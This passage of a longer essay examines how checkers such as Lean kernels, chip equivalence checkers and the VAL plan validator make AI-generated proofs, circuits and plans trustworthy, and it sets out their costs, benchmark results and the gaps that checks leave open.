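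The response has been to prove the checkers themselves correct. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the added assurance takes very little time. Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, but a bad proof would also have had to get past nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently.

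A kernel that has been proved correct still depends on other software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings, which made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. The bug was outside the kernel's logic, and its finders discovered it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Checking the exported proof with a kernel written in Rust, as Sutherland did with nanoda, avoids relying on that part of Lean.

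### Proving the wrong statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will ever pass.

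This kind of mistake only wastes attempts. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is much worse, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. For instance, a theorem about all numbers that are both even and odd is true but worthless, because no such numbers exist. Suppose that 5% of formal statements are accidentally trivial, and that a model can prove all of those but only 1% of the correctly stated ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it will prove the 50 trivial ones and about 10 others. More than 80% of the accepted proofs are then useless, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly. This share grows as the real problems get harder.

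In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested which checks catch which tricks. Seven small files all compiled. One contained a genuine proof, and the other six appeared to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5.

| Trick | Files | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition | 3 | a person reading the statement and its definitions |
| Added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof | 2 | Lean's list of the axioms a theorem depends on |
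| Skipping the kernel | 1 | running the kernel again on the compiled file |

The last two rows take almost no effort to check. A person has to check the first, and the work depends on how much they have to read. The Riemann hypothesis required very little reading, because a human project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already put the statement into Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory examined it. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only that statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

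Other statements need far more reading. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it, but knowing what the proof establishes would require reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. At an assumed rate of 100 lines an hour and $100 an hour, that would cost $5,600, about 3,000 times as much as nanoda's check of the entire Riemann proof. When Buzzard wrote about it, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe, since most wrong definitions would make it false. For an open conjecture, a proof is weaker evidence that the definitions are right, because a surprising proof might mean they are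 wrong.

Sometimes the formal statement is right but isn't the one readers care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code could wrongly assume that the main theorem had been formally proved.

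Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a check in Lean may give no confidence in the written argument. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. They also find that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't follow its written one. The result about ambiguity covers all possible texts, so it doesn't stop an expert from confirming that a particular statement says what it should. If the statement is right, the formal proof establishes the theorem regardless of the written argument. A reader who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it separately.

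### Formally verified software

The same checkers can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but until recently the proofs were too expensive for most uses. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) estimated that its proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Writing the top-level specification took only about four person-months. At the same $100,000 a year, the specification would cost about $33,000 and the proof, excluding the reusable tools and libraries, about $1.1 million.

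If AI makes the proof nearly free, the specification becomes the main cost of assurance. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. Those were last year's models, but even at a 27% success rate, with attempts at $1 each, a success would cost about $3.70 on average, so the loop would save money whenever the alternative costs more. This calculation leaves out the cost of writing and reviewing the specifications, which the benchmark supplied. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura discusses the growing importance of specifications as AI writes more of the code.

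Specifications are expensive to write. The specification for a payroll program, for example, has to state the tax rules for every kind of employee, and a proof cannot establish that the company has understood those rules correctly. Someone has to read the law, ask the payroll department and resolve the cases where the department's answers differ from the law. A complete specification may be nearly as long as the program.

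One way to save money is to specify only the most important properties. Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's description, the engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run it against the production code on the same inputs. The proofs cover the model completely, but only tests check that the production code matches it, so α for the whole system is small but not zero. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete website that passes its official test suites, with proofs for only a few parts. This division of effort seems sensible, since a badly placed button costs much less than a security hole.

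A program with a proof of correctness can still fail in ways its specification leaves out. Lean-zip, a compression program, has such a proof, but a later search found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs. The search found no errors in the proved code.

### Proof without understanding

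In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race to solve them harms mathematics. In generate-then-check terms, they object to the specification, because a kernel accepts any valid proof, however little anyone can learn from it.

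The first version of the Riemann proof fits that description. Jay reports that only one of its 175,187 files contained comments, and that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds the tools it needs. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long. It reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so after two days of work the theorem had been certified but only partly explained.

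A verified proof gives mathematicians something reliable to study, and machines can now do some of the work of shortening it. Sernau's release included a second version of about 300,000 lines, whose extra length comes from documentation and a clearer structure. Alpöge describes the original proof as only a step and intends to explain and simplify it. Less famous work also benefits. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to check and improve research papers, and gives instructions for doing the same. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a large, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

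Whether a buyer needs an explanation as well as a checked proof depends on what the proof is for. Gary Miller's fast test for whether a number is prime is guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A programmer who uses the test needs to know only that the hypothesis is true, so a proof accepted by the kernel would be enough. A number theorist who hopes to adapt the argument to another problem would still have to spend months working out why it holds.

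## Chip designs checked by simulation and formal tools

A bug that gets past a chipmaker's tests can cost tens of millions of dollars, because the company may have to manufacture the chip again, whereas a software company can send out a fix. A language model can still be worth using on chip designs if it starts from a working circuit and a formal tool can prove that its changes don't alter the circuit's behaviour. A circuit that the model designs from scratch is harder to check.

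### From code to silicon

Engineers describe a digital chip's logic in code, often in a language called Verilog. Most of it is register-transfer-level (RTL) code. A register stores a few bits and can take a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. RTL code states how each register's next value depends on the current values and inputs. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, describe the stages that follow, which in outline are:

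1. Engineers simulate the RTL code. A program called a testbench feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.
2. Synthesis software turns the code into a network of logic gates.
3. Other software arranges the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them, and engineers check the timing and the manufacturing rules.
4. At tape-out, the engineers send the finished layout to the factory, which makes the chips.
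5. Engineers test the first chips. If they find a serious bug, they correct the design and the factory makes the chip again, which is called a respin.

Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible input pairs, and at a billion pairs per second, trying them all would take 585 years.

Formal equivalence checking covers every input without running each one, but it needs a second version of the circuit for comparison. Suppose the original output is "a AND (b OR c)" and a model rewrites it as "(a AND b) OR c". *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) explains how a checker would handle this. It connects both versions to the same inputs and adds logic that signals when their outputs differ. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for inputs that trigger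 the signal. Here it could return a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, for which the original gives 0 and the rewrite gives 1. The model can use that counterexample to fix its rewrite. For the correct rewrite "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)", the solver would prove that no such inputs exist.

Registers make this harder, because an output can depend on inputs from many cycles earlier. The checker has to show that the two versions match after a reset, and that if they match in one cycle, they also match in the next. Ghorab and colleagues limited this reasoning to 30 cycles, so a bug that takes longer to appear could go undetected.

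They also compared equivalence checking with ordinary tests. They removed one module at a time from small chip designs and asked 11 open models to rewrite it. The designs came from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures submitted circuits. The projects' own testbenches passed 95% to 97% of the code that compiled, but only 19% to 23% of all attempts by the four largest models were equivalent to the original. If the testbenches passed compiled code from all four models at similar rates, nearly three-quarters of the modules that passed were not equivalent.

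Half of these testbenches contained at most one check on the output, and professional testbenches are much more thorough. The models also had to guess the missing module's function from the rest of the design, so some rejected modules may have been acceptable.

### What a missed bug costs

To make a chip, the factory needs a set of masks, which work like stencils. An advanced chip has more than 60 patterned layers, each with its own mask. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, written in 2022, gives these approximate costs:

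| Manufacturing process | Cost of a mask set |
|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nanometres | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nanometres | over $1 million |
| 7 nanometres | over $10 million |
| 3 nanometres | approaching $40 million |

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) puts the cost at over $30 million for the newest 2-nanometre process. A respin may replace only some of the masks, but the factory also has to process new wafers and package the chips, which takes a few months according to SemiAnalysis. Intel first switched on an Ice Lake server chip in December 2018, but the chip needed six revisions and didn't launch until April 2021. According to TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), it usually takes about six months to get from tape-out to a finished chip, and the process starts again if the chip fails.

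The delay can cost far more than the masks. Lapedus (2026), in *Foundryecosystem Report*, quotes an analyst who cut a 2026 forecast for shipments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks from between 12,000 and 14,000 to 6,000 because of a delay. At about $5 million per rack, that would postpone $30 billion to $40 billion of sales. The analyst still expected Nvidia to ship as many racks in total, so sales of other models would make up for much of this. Delays can have causes other than design bugs, but a bug that held up production for as long would have a similar effect.

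For a less extreme chip, suppose a respin costs $10 million in masks and wafers and delays sales by four months, at $20 million of lost profit per month. L is then $90 million, which can justify heavy spending on verification. *Design Conductor* (2026) reports that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million to bring to market, and that estimates often put verification at more than half of total spending. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites an estimate of $154 million for verification. SemiAnalysis considers some widely quoted design costs much too high, and knows of start-ups that completed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million in total. Even at $50 million, spending half on verification would come to $25 million.

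### How often the first chip works

In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, conducted with Wilson Research Group, verification took about half of project time and most projects were behind schedule. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits if chipmakers worry about bugs.

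Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, reported in a blog post, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), that only 5% of the chip respondents said their first silicon was successful, compared with 14.4% in 2024. An overwhelming majority reported multiple spins before production. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4%, but a change in who answered could explain part of it.

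Foster warns that the survey doesn't establish why success fell. Chips now contain more processors and AI accelerators, depend more on software and have more safety and security requirements. These changes happened together, so the survey can't separate their effects. Participation was also particularly strong among people working on processors and AI accelerators, and their success rate may not apply to simple controller chips.

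Comparisons with earlier surveys are less reliable. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports a historical success rate of around 30%, followed by 24% and then 14% in the 2024 survey. But according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the surveys from 2007 to 2022 recruited respondents from industry lists, while those since 2024 have used a commercial sample provider and screened for relevant experience. The questions stayed the same, but the two groups of respondents may differ, so Siemens EDA advises caution about exact comparisons between them. Some questions in the 2024 survey also had an unusually high number of missing answers.

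A first-silicon success rate of 5% doesn't mean that verification has an α of 95%, because verification may catch thousands of bugs in a design and miss one that forces a respin. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a second version isn't always a failure. A Synopsys executive quoted by Semiconductor Engineering attributed 70% of respins to design errors caused by specification changes, which even a perfect check against the outdated specification wouldn't catch.

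### Rewriting a working circuit to save power

The strongest case for using a language model in chip design is to improve a circuit that already works. Each clock tick uses power in the registers it reaches, even if their values don't change. Clock gating saves power by blocking the clock from registers that don't need to update. Commercial tools can do some of this automatically, but engineers usually have to rewrite the RTL code to do the rest.

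Chang, Kim and Shin (2027), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, a paper for a January 2027 conference, gave this job to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model first writes simulated workloads for idle, typical and peak use, and the user chooses which one to optimise for. Four agents then take turns, each with instructions for one technique:

- The first makes a register load only when its input is valid.
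- The second tightens the conditions under which a register loads.
- The third splits up registers whose bits change at different rates. For example, the upper four bits of an eight-bit counter change only once every 16 cycles, so they can have their own gate.
- The fourth rearranges calculations to avoid unnecessary updates.

When an agent submits a rewrite, a commercial equivalence checker compares it with the original. If they are equivalent, other software synthesises the new version and simulates it under the chosen workload. The system accepts the rewrite only if it uses less power than the last accepted version, takes up at most 10% more area than the original and meets the timing target. Otherwise the agent receives the reason for the rejection and tries again. After ten submissions without an acceptance, the system discards that agent's changes, and the next agent starts from the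 last accepted version.

Chang and colleagues tested this on five designs with three workloads each. They compared it with a commercial power-saving tool and with a simpler set-up that used one agent and no instructions for specific techniques. The table shows the average power reduction for each design and the share of its register bits that already had clock gating.

| Design | Already gated | Commercial tool | One agent | Four agents |
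|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Decryption circuit | 81% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Serial port | 80% | 21% | 11% | 29% |
| SD card controller | 95% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| RISC-V processor core | 97% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Average | | 4.1% | 8.6% | 23.6% |

The four agents saved power in all 15 cases, by up to 59%. But the encryption circuit, which initially had little clock gating, raised the average considerably. A company whose engineers have already optimised a design would probably see savings closer to those for the processor core.

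Dividing the work among four agents helped more than giving the model better instructions. A single agent with all four sets of instructions in its prompt improved only nine of the 15 cases and saved 8.5% on average. When the instructions were available in separate documents instead, the agent never opened them.

The searches took 7 to 84 minutes, compared with 1 to 6 for the commercial tool. Most of the search time went on equivalence checking and synthesis, so a faster language model would help only a little. Some of the commercial tool's rewrites also failed because the checker couldn't prove them equivalent, and some of those may have been false rejections of correct rewrites.

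#### Why it is cheap to try

The company can keep its existing circuit if a search fails, so F in the break-even rule is only the value of the power saving. If a circuit draws one watt in each of 100,000 chips that run continuously for four years, cutting its power by 4% would save about 140,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about $14,000 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If each search costs $50 in model use, computing and software licences, searching pays as long as more than one search in 280 succeeds.

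On these assumptions, the limit of ten submissions may be too low. If one agent's technique is worth $3,500 and another submission costs $5, an eleventh is worth making when its chance of success is better than 1 in 700.

This calculation depends on the sound check on behaviour. With an L of $90 million, a $14,000 saving justifies at most a 1 in 6,400 chance of putting a bug into the finished chip. To show by audits alone that the risk is that low, engineers would need to audit about 19,000 rewrites and find no bugs, according to the 3/n rule. A proof of equivalence makes those audits unnecessary if the checker works and the engineers have set it up correctly.

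Equivalence checking covers only the circuit's logic. Chang and colleagues checked timing after synthesis, but one version of the SD card controller that had met its target missed it by four picoseconds once the design included the clock wiring. This error does little harm because engineers check timing again before tape-out. The power saving also depends on how customers use the chip. The rewrites made for idle use lowered the processor core's power by 6.1% when it was idle but did not lower it at peak load. None of the rewrites increased average power under any of the three workloads, so optimizing for the wrong one would have reduced the saving without increasing power use.

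### Designing a circuit from a specification

A new circuit has no earlier version to compare with. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, use a reference model instead, which is an ordinary program written in C that calculates the right outputs. Chip companies often write such models anyway, so this may add little to their costs. Their system works as follows:

1. It splits the C program into its component functions and starts with those that don't depend on any others.
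2. GPT-5 writes a circuit for each function.
3. An equivalence checker compares the circuit with the function. If they differ, it returns an input for which the outputs disagree.
4. A model uses the counterexample to correct the circuit, with up to 20 rounds of corrections.
5. Once a component passes, later circuits can use it.

The tests covered arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, with 20 runs for each component. Depending on the component, 5% to 95% of runs passed on the first attempt, and 70% to 100% passed after corrections. On one component, 95% of runs succeeded when the model received counterexamples, compared with 55% when it received only a message that its circuit was wrong.

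Splitting the work into components also helped. The largest circuit, a 16-bit adder, took about 1,130 lines including its components, and the model never succeeded when it had to write and debug them all at once. Given the success rates for the adder and its two main parts when handled separately, at most 81% of complete runs would succeed. An operator could do better by retrying only the failed component.

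The finished circuits were correct but usually worse than an engineer's. The 8-bit multiplier was 37% larger than the hand-optimised version and took 85% longer to produce a result, while the 16-bit one was 21% larger and took 42% longer. If a slow multiplier forces the whole chip to run at a lower clock speed, every customer gets a slower chip. The circuits passed verification because Li and colleagues required only correct outputs. Adding limits on area and delay, as Chang and colleagues did, would lower the acceptance rate, and some circuits might never pass.

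An engineer is also a more expensive fallback than an existing circuit. But a successful attempt can save the engineer days of work and provide a proven circuit to optimise. The engineer can then check each new version against the same reference model, and the company has a working circuit to fall back on, as in the clock-gating experiment.

As with a ported program, the check treats any bug in the reference model as correct behaviour. Li and colleagues wrote the 8-bit models by hand and had to prepare the 16-bit ones for the tool. They also left for future work complex control logic, such as deciding which of several requests to serve first. Industrial components can be thousands of lines long, so these results don't show that a model can design a complete commercial chip.

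The generator's price matters little at this stage. In *ChipBench* (2026), which tested models available in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 31% of Verilog tasks on the first attempt and a DeepSeek coding model passed 29%, but Claude cost about 275 times as much per success. With a sound checker, the DeepSeek model is clearly better value for those tasks. But even Claude's cost was only about $9 on the benchmark's scale, trivial compared with a week of an engineer's time or a $30 million mask set.

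### Correct blocks in a faulty system

Replacing an old block with an equivalent one is safer than adding a new block that has been proven to meet its own specification. If the replacement gives the same outputs as the original in every cycle, the logic in the rest of the chip will behave as it did before, so earlier tests of the system's logic still apply. The proof for a new block doesn't rule out a conflict between its specification and those of other blocks.

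Suppose a processor sends a request to a memory controller and waits for the reply. A power manager switches off the controller after 1,000 cycles without a new request. If the reply takes 1,200 cycles, the controller loses power before it can answer, and the processor waits forever. Proving each of the three blocks correct separately would not reveal the problem, because each meets its specification and no specification requires the power manager to wait for outstanding replies.

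Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes a growing risk that a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, every formal property passes and the software starts up in an emulator. Different teams often test the software, power management and security separately, and some assumptions remain unstated until engineers switch on the first chip.

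A property of the whole system, such as that every request eventually gets a reply, is hard to prove because each additional bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. The small processor core in the clock-gating experiment has 2,319 one-bit storage elements, so it has up to 2<sup>2319</sup> states. Formal tools don't examine these one at a time, but Zheng and colleagues report that the growth in states still limits the size of design the tools can handle. For the complete chip, engineers rely heavily on simulation and on emulators, which run a design on special hardware. Both can test blocks working together, but only in situations somebody sets up.

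Li and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by checking the parts of each arithmetic circuit and also checking the assembled circuit against the complete C function. This works because a short program defines everything the circuit should do. A chip that runs customers' software and changes its power use as it heats up has no comparably simple definition of correct behaviour.

### AI inside the verification process

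Language models can now produce whole designs quickly. *Design Conductor* describes an agent that designed a processor capable of running Linux, and the agent's successor took 80 hours to design an AI accelerator. But if verification takes half of a project's time, the project would finish only twice as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. Chipmakers therefore also want AI to speed up verification.

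In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across verification. The survey's definition included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% doesn't measure language model use. The main uses were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing how much of a design the tests cover. The most commonly reported benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting suitable data and trusting its results, rather than cost.

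These uses carry different risks. If a model misidentifies the cause of a failure, the engineer usually loses some hours before finding that the proposed fix doesn't work. A weak test written by a model can leave a bug undetected until after manufacture. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues note that a formal tool may accept a model's assertion (a statement of how the circuit should behave) even though it doesn't express what the designers intended. An engineer can catch this by reviewing the assertion before the tool runs, but that review adds to v.

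The clearest commercial example of faster design is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that the company's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended clock frequency and power. Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between the two companies' engineers also contributed, so the speed can't be credited to AI alone. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time to bring a leading-edge chip to market, but that includes manufacturing and testing after tape-out, so comparing it with the nine months overstates how much faster Jalapeño was designed.

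## Plans checked by a plan validator

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and a solution is a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Researchers have been building programs to solve these tasks, called classical planners, for decades. In planning, the trusted alternative to a language model is often a classical planner that finds an answer in seconds on one processor core, whereas for most code, proofs and chip designs it is an expert's time. We can therefore give the same tasks to a planner and a language model and compare what each solves and what it costs.

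### How a validator steps through a plan

Suppose a truck and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a shop. The standard language for writing this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The delivery domain needs three actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Stops being true | Becomes true |
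|---|---|---|---|
| Load at X | truck at X, parcel at X | parcel at X | parcel in truck |
| Drive from X to Y | truck at X, road from X to Y | truck at X | truck at Y |
| Unload at X | truck at X, parcel in truck | parcel in truck | parcel at X |

A plan validator, usually VAL, takes the domain file, the problem file and a proposed plan. It starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, it updates the facts and moves on; otherwise, it rejects the plan. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true.

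The plan "load at the depot, drive to the shop, unload at the shop" passes. "Drive to the shop, unload at the shop" fails at the second action because the parcel isn't in the truck. "Load at the depot, drive to the shop" breaks no rule but fails because the parcel is still in the truck at the end. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) describes how VAL's detailed output distinguishes an unmet precondition from an unreached goal. The generator can therefore be given the reason for a failure.

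Checking each action takes only a few lookups, even in a plan with a thousand actions. Finding a plan can take far more work. With ten parcels and five places, each parcel can be at any of the places or in the truck, and the truck can be at any of the places, which gives about 300 million possible situations. Planners are designed to examine as few of these as possible, but on hard tasks they run out of time or memory.

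### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and critics reject

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a general design for planning with an unreliable model, which they call LLM-Modulo:

1. The model proposes a plan and, if necessary, translates it into the format that each critic needs.
2. Hard critics check correctness. VAL can be one of them, and another might check a budget. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
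3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one fault or a list of every fault.
4. Once all the hard critics accept a plan, the system returns it.

Every plan the system returns has passed every hard critic, so it is correct if the critics are sound and together cover all the requirements. But the system is not guaranteed to find a plan, even when one exists, because it can return only plans the model proposes. Given enough time and memory, a planner that searches systematically will either find a plan or exhaust the possibilities and prove that there is none.

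This difference matters when a task is impossible. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 block-stacking tasks with goals that no plan could reach. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. VAL would have rejected all 54 plans, but an operator can't tell from rejections whether the task is impossible or the model isn't good enough. The operator pays for every attempt allowed and then for the fallback.

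Even on solvable tasks, many runs end with nothing. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four kinds of scheduling task with at most ten rounds each. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Task | Correct on its own | Correct with critics |
|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with a budget | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 39.4% | 47.0% |
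| Meeting friends around a city | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 72.9% | 88.8% |

A specification can also omit part of the task. The meeting task was to meet as many friends as possible, but its critic checked only that each meeting was feasible, so a plan to meet just one friend would have passed.

### What planning cost in late 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues compared o1-preview with Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner. The Blocksworld tasks involved restacking sets of at most five blocks. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the meaningful names.

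| Task set | o1-preview solved | o1-preview's average time | Fast Downward solved | Fast Downward's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 40 s | 100% | 0.12 s |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 37.3% | 111 s | 100% | 0.12 s |
| Logistics | 94% | 84 s | 100% | 0.13 s |
| Logistics, renamed | 52% | 167 s | 100% | 0.13 s |

At an assumed $0.05 per core-hour, Fast Downward would solve 100,000 such tasks for about $0.17. At the prices Valmeekam and colleagues paid, one attempt per task would have cost about $20 with GPT-4o-mini and $42,000 with o1-preview. By the break-even rule, neither model would have been worth using at any accuracy, because the fallback, Fast Downward, cost less per task than a single attempt.

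Where there was no planner as an alternative, a cheap model with a verifier was sometimes the best choice. On the calendar tasks, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds of feedback from a sound verifier got 97% right for $2.48, while o1-mini alone got 94% right for $2.70.

On harder tasks, the cheaper model could cost more per correct plan. On 110 Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview alone solved 26 for $52, or $2.00 per correct plan. With a verifier and seven rounds, it solved 108 for $139, or $1.29 per plan. The cheaper o1-mini, with the same kind of help, solved only 11 for $41, or $3.71 per plan.

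### Frontier models against the best planners

These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; later revised to include Gemini 3.1 Pro) used 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the answers. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task on one core. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won the 2023 International Planning Competition's category for finding any valid plan.

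| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restacking blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches | 44 | 23 |
| Floortile: robots painting a floor | 25 | 21 |
| Miconic: running a lift | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers: exploring a planet | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes through a maze | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner: collecting tools to tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
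| Transport: delivering packages | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 234 |

Gemini's overall lead is small and depends on the choice of domains. Without the sandwich tasks, it would trail by 201 to 211. But the results overturn Kambhampati and colleagues' claim, in the full title of their paper, that language models can't plan. They based it on models such as GPT-4, which produced a working plan about 12% of the time on simple tasks. On the 360 harder tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

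Familiar names helped the models, but Gemini still solved 231 tasks when random strings replaced the names. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, so memory may have helped it in those. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the familiar names.

A small model trained for planning can fail in domains it wasn't trained on. Belcamino and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains, but for none in two unfamiliar domains. Using results from the plan validator VAL as a training reward sped up training but didn't help with unfamiliar domains.

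There is still reason to check every plan, since Gemini failed on 115 tasks. The planners also still need fewer computing resources. They often run for only seconds on a single core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude.

#### Shortest plans

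All of these comparisons accept any valid plan, however long. If the operator needs the shortest plan, VAL isn't enough, because it checks only whether a plan works and can't rule out a shorter one. Corrêa and colleagues consider classical planners decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues offer a partial counterexample in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks that required building one tower from blocks buried among many others. With a 60-second limit, two classical planners failed once the tower needed more than about 25 blocks, while Gemini found shortest plans for some towers of over 100.

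In that set, 58% of the model's answers were valid and only 21% were as short as possible. The share that were as short as possible fell to 10% when every tower contained two of the required blocks. Bohnet and colleagues could recognise a shortest plan only because they had chosen tasks for which a formula gives the minimum length. For such tasks, a short program could also write the plan, so an operator would need neither a planner nor a model.

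### Having the model improve the planner

An operator with many similar tasks can pay once for a model to produce a heuristic that makes the planner faster. A heuristic is a function that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. In greedy best-first search, the planner repeatedly takes the situation with the lowest estimate and works out where each possible action would lead. The planner applies the actions itself, so a bad heuristic slows the search but can't make the plan invalid, just as a bad drafter can't change the text in speculative decoding.

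In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked a model for 25 heuristics per domain, tried them on training tasks and kept the best. For Blocksworld, the chosen function gave each misplaced block one point, plus two for every block on top of it. The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 cost $0.77 per domain and solved 373 of 720 new tasks. The best traditional heuristic solved 324, even though it ran in a fast C++ planner and DeepSeek R1's heuristics ran in a slow Python one.

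On the project's *leaderboard*, GPT-5's heuristics now solve 450 of the 720 tasks, or 62.5%. When GPT-5 wrote the plans itself, it solved 57% of similar tasks from the same eight domains. The heuristics did slightly better, and the operator can reuse them on every later task without paying for the model again.

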